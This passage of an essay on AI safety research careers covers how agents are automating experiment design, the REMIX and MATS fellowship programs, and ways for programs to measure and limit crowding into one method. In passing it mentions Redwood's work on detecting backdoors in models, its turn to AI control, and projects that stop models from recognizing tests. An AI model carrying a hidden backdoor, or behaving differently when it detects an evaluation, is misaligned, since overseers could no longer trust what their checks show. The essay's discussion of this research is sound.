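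A newcomer could respond by concentrating on experiment design, a skill that carries over well between methods. But agents are improving at this too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one high-end processor. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding model, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

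They measured efficiency by comparing how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the human experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, roughly the length of a MATS fellowship. The quality of the models' final results doubled only about every 14.6 months.

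These tasks were unusually favorable to AI because each had a clear score that the model could check as it went, which is rare in alignment research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

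Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 official AI submissions they classified, or in any of the human submissions. The human experts, like the better models, mostly combined existing ideas. These results offer little support for the idea that creativity will protect a newcomer from automation.

*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving, where people seem to have more of an advantage. In the tests by Baig and colleagues, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of pairs of safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. The test had only 92 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in August 2026. As automation advances, the company expects the least automatable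 tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress. Even so, The Rundown AI reports that one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

A newcomer has more reason to specialize in a problem than in a method. Someone who studies how to tell whether a model is deceiving its users can learn which tests are misleading and which results would matter, then try probes, sparse autoencoders or newer methods. If a method fails, most of that knowledge remains useful. This expertise takes longer to build and is harder to show in a first paper, so a short project on one method may still be the best way to begin.

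She also has to be careful about what she delegates to AI. Anthropic cites research showing that people who use AI assistance become less engaged in their work and put less effort into it. Nanda recommends that people use a language model only as a tutor when they are coding to learn, because otherwise they won't understand what they have made. Someone who has never had to work out why a baseline was too weak may not notice when an agent uses a weak one.

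AI agents also create a risk that a mixed profile does not remove. If they become better than people at designing every kind of experiment, that skill will lose value for researchers in all methods at once. Advice from AI could also make researchers' choices more alike. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. If many newcomers ask the same few models for a topic, they may choose the same topics, whereas those who bring their own questions and ask the models for objections or stronger baselines are less likely to converge.

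## How could fellowship programs and funders spread the risk?

Most newcomers choose from the projects a program offers them, so the people who run and fund programs largely decide how concentrated a cohort will be. Two Berkeley programs took nearly opposite approaches in the winter of 2022–23, a year before the rush into SAEs. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave a large group a single methodology in its REMIX program. MATS spread 58 fellows among 17 mentors from Redwood, Anthropic and several other organizations, according to *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*, its profile of an alumnus.

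### REMIX and its single method

In its call for applicants, Redwood Research planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for at least a month. Participants would try to explain how a small language model performs some behavior, such as choosing "Bob" as the next word after "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to". They needed no interpretability experience or research plan, because Redwood staff would direct the work by default. Participants could explore with any technique, but they had to apply a technique called causal scrubbing to every serious result they submitted for internal review.

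Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* puts it, a claim about how a network works implies that some activations can change without affecting the behavior. One of Redwood's test cases was a model that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Suppose someone claims that one part of this model records only whether the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Replacing that part's activations with those from another string that has the same property should then change nothing. If the model is right 98 percent of the time before the swaps and 74 percent afterwards, and guessing would score 50, the explanation accounts for half of the performance above chance:

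(74 − 50) / (98 − 50) = 0.5

Redwood Research imposed one method because its staff expected a large group without an agreed standard of evidence to produce unreliable research. They thought causal scrubbing would make review much more efficient, although it can reject explanations but not confirm them. Redwood had also built software for these experiments, wanted practice at running a large collaborative project, and hoped to hire some of the participants.

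Applicants could read about the risks in the call for applicants, where Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, wrote that researchers had picked behaviors unusually easy to explain. He also thought this kind of work might become less informative after about ten more projects.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that explanations published over the years got unimpressive scores under causal scrubbing, and that both of them had become much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Shlegeris's doubts grew while the program was running. During a week-long break, he walked around the empty classroom wondering whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much effort. In early 2023 Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage, and later that year it turned to AI control. Looking back, Shlegeris thinks Redwood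 should basically not have done interpretability, and Greenblatt agrees.

One participant's comment after finishing, that life could sometimes be an order of magnitude better, describes an enjoyable month rather than its effect on a career. Redwood's chief executive at the time, Nate Thomas, later called scaling too quickly an "unforced error" and attributed it partly to Redwood not having a very clear idea of what research it wanted to produce. He was writing about the whole organization, but the same lack of clarity matters in a program that brings in dozens of people to use one method.

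REMIX was probably less risky for careers than its design suggests, because it was short. If 40 people each work on a method for one month, they spend 40 months in total. Ten fellows who each work on it for three months and then take a 12-month extension spend 150, and each could lose over a year's work. REMIX was also built around a method for checking explanations, and poor scores on that check helped change the minds of Redwood's leaders about interpretability roughly a year after they took it up.

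### How MATS hedges

MATS says in its winter 2023–24 retrospective that it aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" when choosing mentors, and that a mentor's value depends on which others the program has already chosen. A fifth mentor on a crowded topic may add less than the first on a neglected one, even if the fifth is the better researcher.

In the summer 2023 MATS program, about a third of final projects involved evaluations and demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. A reader worried that MATS was neglecting speculative ideas in favor of work with quick, visible results, and tentatively suggested cutting both shares by half or more. MATS's Ryan Kidd replied on the forum LessWrong that projects which frequently "touch reality" often do the most to reduce catastrophic risk. He wrote that MATS supported speculative work mainly for its exploration value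 and to "hedge our bets".

In 2023, Kidd's examples of emerging or neglected work included activation engineering, the kind of steering that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 two years later. MATS could not have known then which of its unusual projects would become useful, so it made sense to support several.

A program can't diversify at will. In the same discussion, MATS said its funders' preferences partly determined its mix of mentors. MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for other funders so it could support more speculative research. It had also turned away only about two people who offered to mentor, so choosing differently among the volunteers would have changed little.

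### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. The same sum works for a cohort's methods. If sᵢ is the share of fellows who use method i, then

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

effective number of methods = 1/H

If a cohort of 60 has 36 fellows on one popular method and 6 on each of four others, the sum of the squared shares (H) is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40. The effective number of methods, 1/H, is therefore only 2.5. If the program limits the popular method to 20 fellows and puts 10 on each of the others, H falls to 0.22 and the effective number rises to 4.5.

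A program's measured diversity depends on how it sorts its projects. REMIX would look diverse by the number of behaviors its participants studied, but a count of required methods would give 1. Published figures can also be too coarse to measure diversity well. If each of MATS's 60 fellows in summer 2023 had one topic, the published shares would put 20 on evaluations and demonstrations, 12 on mechanistic interpretability and 28 on everything else. The cohort would have 2.7 effective topics if those 28 fellows all shared one topic, and 6.3 if each had a different one.

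Even with perfect labels, the effective number is too high when several methods share an assumption that could fail, as SAEs and the two newer tools in the CHIVE experiments do. To allow for this, let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between the fortunes of methods i and j, with a value of 1 when i and j are the same method. Then add up the following over every pair, including each method paired with itself:

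H* = sum of sᵢ × sⱼ × ρᵢⱼ

If everyone using a method succeeds or fails with it, the effective number of independent bets is 1/H*, as in the formula for researchers' careers. The table gives this number for the two cohorts.

| How the methods are related | 36 fellows on the popular method | 20 fellows on the popular method |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The popular method and two others have correlation 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
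| The same three always succeed or fail together | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| All five have correlation 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The cap adds 2.0 effective bets if the methods are independent, but only about 0.2 if all five are moderately correlated. Organizers won't know the correlations, but they can ask what single finding would discredit both methods in each pair. If they can easily think of one, moving fellows between those two methods gives little protection.

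### Seven remedies

Programs and funders can try to prevent concentration, help fellows learn sooner that a method is failing, or reduce the harm afterwards. The costs below are rough estimates for 60 fellows working 12 weeks each, or 720 fellow-weeks. They assume that a project outside the popular method is worth 20 percent less, a baseline takes one week, a second project takes three, and ten people need 16 weeks of bridge funding (money to support them between positions).

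| Remedy | What it reduces | Rough cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cohort breakdown | Newcomers' ignorance of crowding | A few days of staff time | Very little |
| Cap on a method | Concentration | 5% of the cohort's output | No measured example |
| Wider mix of mentors | Concentration and reliance on one leader | Recruiting, and perhaps weaker supervision | Indirect, from biomedical research |
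| Required baseline | Time spent on a failing method | 8% of fellows' time | Several reversed results |
| Short second project | Each fellow's exposure | 25% of fellows' time | Mixed |
| Credit for negative results | Loss of value when a method fails | More careful reviewing | A few cases |
| Bridge funding | Harm after a method fails | 22% more funded time | Indirect, from delayed grants |

Publishing a breakdown by research area takes little effort but may not change much. MATS's figures let an outsider challenge its priorities in public, and the program later set a target to reduce interpretability's share. But a newcomer might take a method's large share as a recommendation. The figures would help her most if she saw them before applying, and if they showed the number of people training SAEs instead of grouping all interpretability work together.

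A cap on the share of fellows using one approach works best when organizers apply it to their choice of mentors, because fellows can't easily switch away from a mentor's method once they arrive. MATS's 35 percent target for interpretability was a cap of this kind, but people in a field that broad can still all choose the same technique. A cap on a single technique would encourage people to relabel their projects. Programs would also have to coordinate, because if five programs each let a third of their fellows use the same method, a third of all their fellows may end up using it.

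### The price of changing a scientist's direction

To widen the mix of mentors, a funder can recruit people who already work on neglected topics or pay established mentors to switch. Recruiting is probably much cheaper, judging by *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020). Myers estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction, using data on the US National Institutes of Health's invitations for grant applications on particular topics. He concluded that even a small change requires substantial funding.

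According to an earlier version of Myers's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million per year. Myers described a shift of that size as qualitatively small. The published abstract omits these figures, so they are best treated as a rough indication.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists were far more likely to pursue an invitation that resembled their previous work, and that this familiarity mattered much more than money. Being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

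Myers studied established scientists, so we can infer little from the dollar figure about a fellow with one paper. But if switching costs come from accumulated work, a funder can influence a newcomer for the least money before her first project, and must offer more with each paper she writes on the same method. Redirecting established researchers may sometimes be worth the expense, because Myers found that more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than offset the extra cost.

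### Finding out sooner

Of the seven remedies, requiring a baseline comparison has the best support. Redwood had an experience much like Kantamneni and Engels's with SAEs. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe a Redwood project on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. The team first tried complicated methods partly inspired by causal scrubbing, then found that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt regrets that they took so long to find this out.

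REMIX shows that a program needs to choose its required test carefully. Causal scrubbing checks whether an explanation matches what the network does, but an accurate explanation may still be less useful than a simple probe. A program could ask fellows to compare their method with a simpler one by week four, while they still have time to change projects. Someone other than the mentor should judge whether the baseline is strong enough, because a mentor who wants the method to do well may accept a weak one.

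A short second project would reduce a fellow's dependence on one method but could prevent her from finishing a paper. MATS reviewed the four-month extension that followed its winter 2023–24 program and found that fellows generally felt they had only begun to gain momentum during the ten-week main phase. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work others could readily assess. The second project would therefore fit better in the extension or in a sprint before the program starts. Two fellows could also spend a week building baselines for each other's projects, so that each learns something about a second method.

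Giving credit for negative results would help specialists keep some of the value of their work and would warn others. At Redwood, Greenblatt tried to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was". He read many examples and found many small rules that he could not summarize neatly. Redwood mentioned the finding briefly to REMIX applicants, but according to Shlegeris, most of Greenblatt's interpretability research was never published. Newcomers who later took up similar projects had no paper to learn from.

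A program can encourage people to publish negative results by treating a careful one as a success when it decides who gets an extension. But a badly run experiment can also produce a negative result, so reviewers would have to check that the method had a fair chance, for example by seeing whether it worked on an easier problem.

### Paying for the gap

Some fellows already struggled to find work before SAEs fell out of favor. MATS followed up with 18 of the same extension's 36 participants about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, and three had no job. The other 18 participants are not covered, so the number without a job could be anywhere from 3 to 21. MATS listed lack of backup plans, skill gaps, and the difficulty of moving from a supervised program into industry among the common causes.

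Research suggests that even temporary gaps in funding do damage. *Science, Interrupted*, a study of late grant renewals at the NIH, reports that affected laboratories cut monthly spending by an average of over 20 percent over two years, and by over 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the reduction came from payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants cut less, which is a reason for programs and fellows to have more than one funder.

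According to the Good Science Project, Tham and three coauthors (2024) studied the careers of employees, often graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, whose grant renewals came at least 30 days late. Their main conclusion is the paper's title, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*.

Those people mostly had an existing project to return to, while a displaced specialist also needs a supervisor in a new subject. Bridge funding should therefore pay for a mentor's time as well as the specialist's living costs. Funders would have to distinguish people whose method declined from people whose research was weak, which is hard when both have unsuccessful projects. They should also avoid paying a whole group to retrain in the same method, which would again leave too many people dependent on one method.

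### What a program gives up

Spreading fellows out may mean giving some of them weaker mentors or less promising projects. Suppose that a program's best mentor works on a method with a 30 percent chance of success, and that four other mentors work on independent methods with a 20 percent chance each. If all 60 fellows join the best mentor, the program has a 30 percent chance of at least one success. If 12 fellows join each mentor, the chance rises to

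1 − (0.7 × 0.8⁴) = 0.71

But the average fellow's chance of working on a successful method falls from 30 to 22 percent. The field gains from this arrangement, while the 48 fellows on the weaker methods bear the added risk. A program that assigns people this way has a good reason to offer those fellows bridge funding, or at least to tell them about the tradeoff before they accept a place.

If good mentors are very scarce, fellows may be better off concentrated in one method, even if that method later fails. A fellow who learns how to test ideas from an excellent mentor will still have that skill when she changes methods. A program should therefore be reluctant to recruit a poor supervisor just to add another topic.

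Spreading researchers across methods can also leave groups too small to share training, software and a standard of review, as REMIX participants did. Redwood's later work suggests that a useful group can still be small. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that their first paper on AI control took an average of two or three people about four months. Greenblatt thinks projects often go faster when a few people take full ownership. But their team's next control paper took 16 or 17 months, partly because team members divided their attention between projects.

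A cap of 20 fellows leaves room for several teams doing work of this size, and a program can still share computers, general code and reviewers across methods. It could make an exception for work that needs a large team, such as training SAEs on the largest models.

### Is pragmatic interpretability the next crowd?

The Google DeepMind team's change of direction could affect more newcomers than any program's cap. Nanda said in the announcement that other interpretability researchers should follow. If they do, the field might spread across many problems or concentrate on a new favorite.

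In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects that researchers who take this approach do the extra work of studying a model's internals but still have to beat methods that don't require it. yogesh worries that these researchers will come to count only improvements on a chosen safety measure as progress, and not learning how a model works. Projects would then survive because they beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned much from them.

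yogesh's main example is the natural-language autoencoder, one of the tools in the CHIVE experiments. Its developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool might describe something that isn't there. yogesh argues that it therefore explains little about the model's workings and may also mislead people who use it for safety. The critique doesn't dismiss pragmatic work altogether, but urges researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the measure.

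The best reply is that the DeepMind team recommends a way of choosing projects, not a particular tool, so researchers who follow it might use a probe, a steering vector or a change to the prompt. The team also allows exploratory work and doesn't want ambitious attempts at reverse engineering to stop. Regular comparison with baselines should also expose a weak method before many careers depend on it. Anthropic announced natural-language autoencoders only three months before the negative CHIVE results of August 2026, whereas SAEs had attracted newcomers for about a year and a half before Google DeepMind's results.

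The reply is more persuasive about methods than about assumptions. Most pragmatic projects assume that progress on a task researchers can measure today will help with more capable models later. Steering's weaker effect on Claude Opus 4.5 already casts some doubt on that assumption, and if it fails more generally, probes, prompts and steering could all lose value together. The preference for simple methods could also cause crowding, since newcomers who all begin with a linear probe may write similar papers.

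yogesh's proposal to separate the two goals would at least create bets that could fail for different reasons, but it would discourage projects that combine them, such as auditing games. A funder could support all three kinds of work. For example, it could judge most projects by whether they beat a baseline on a practical task, and reserve a fifth of its places for projects that reviewers judge by what they explain. It would also need to count tasks as well as methods. If twelve fellows use four different tools to stop a model from recognizing tests, they have four methods but only one task, and a new model that behaves well for other reasons could make all twelve projects less useful at once.
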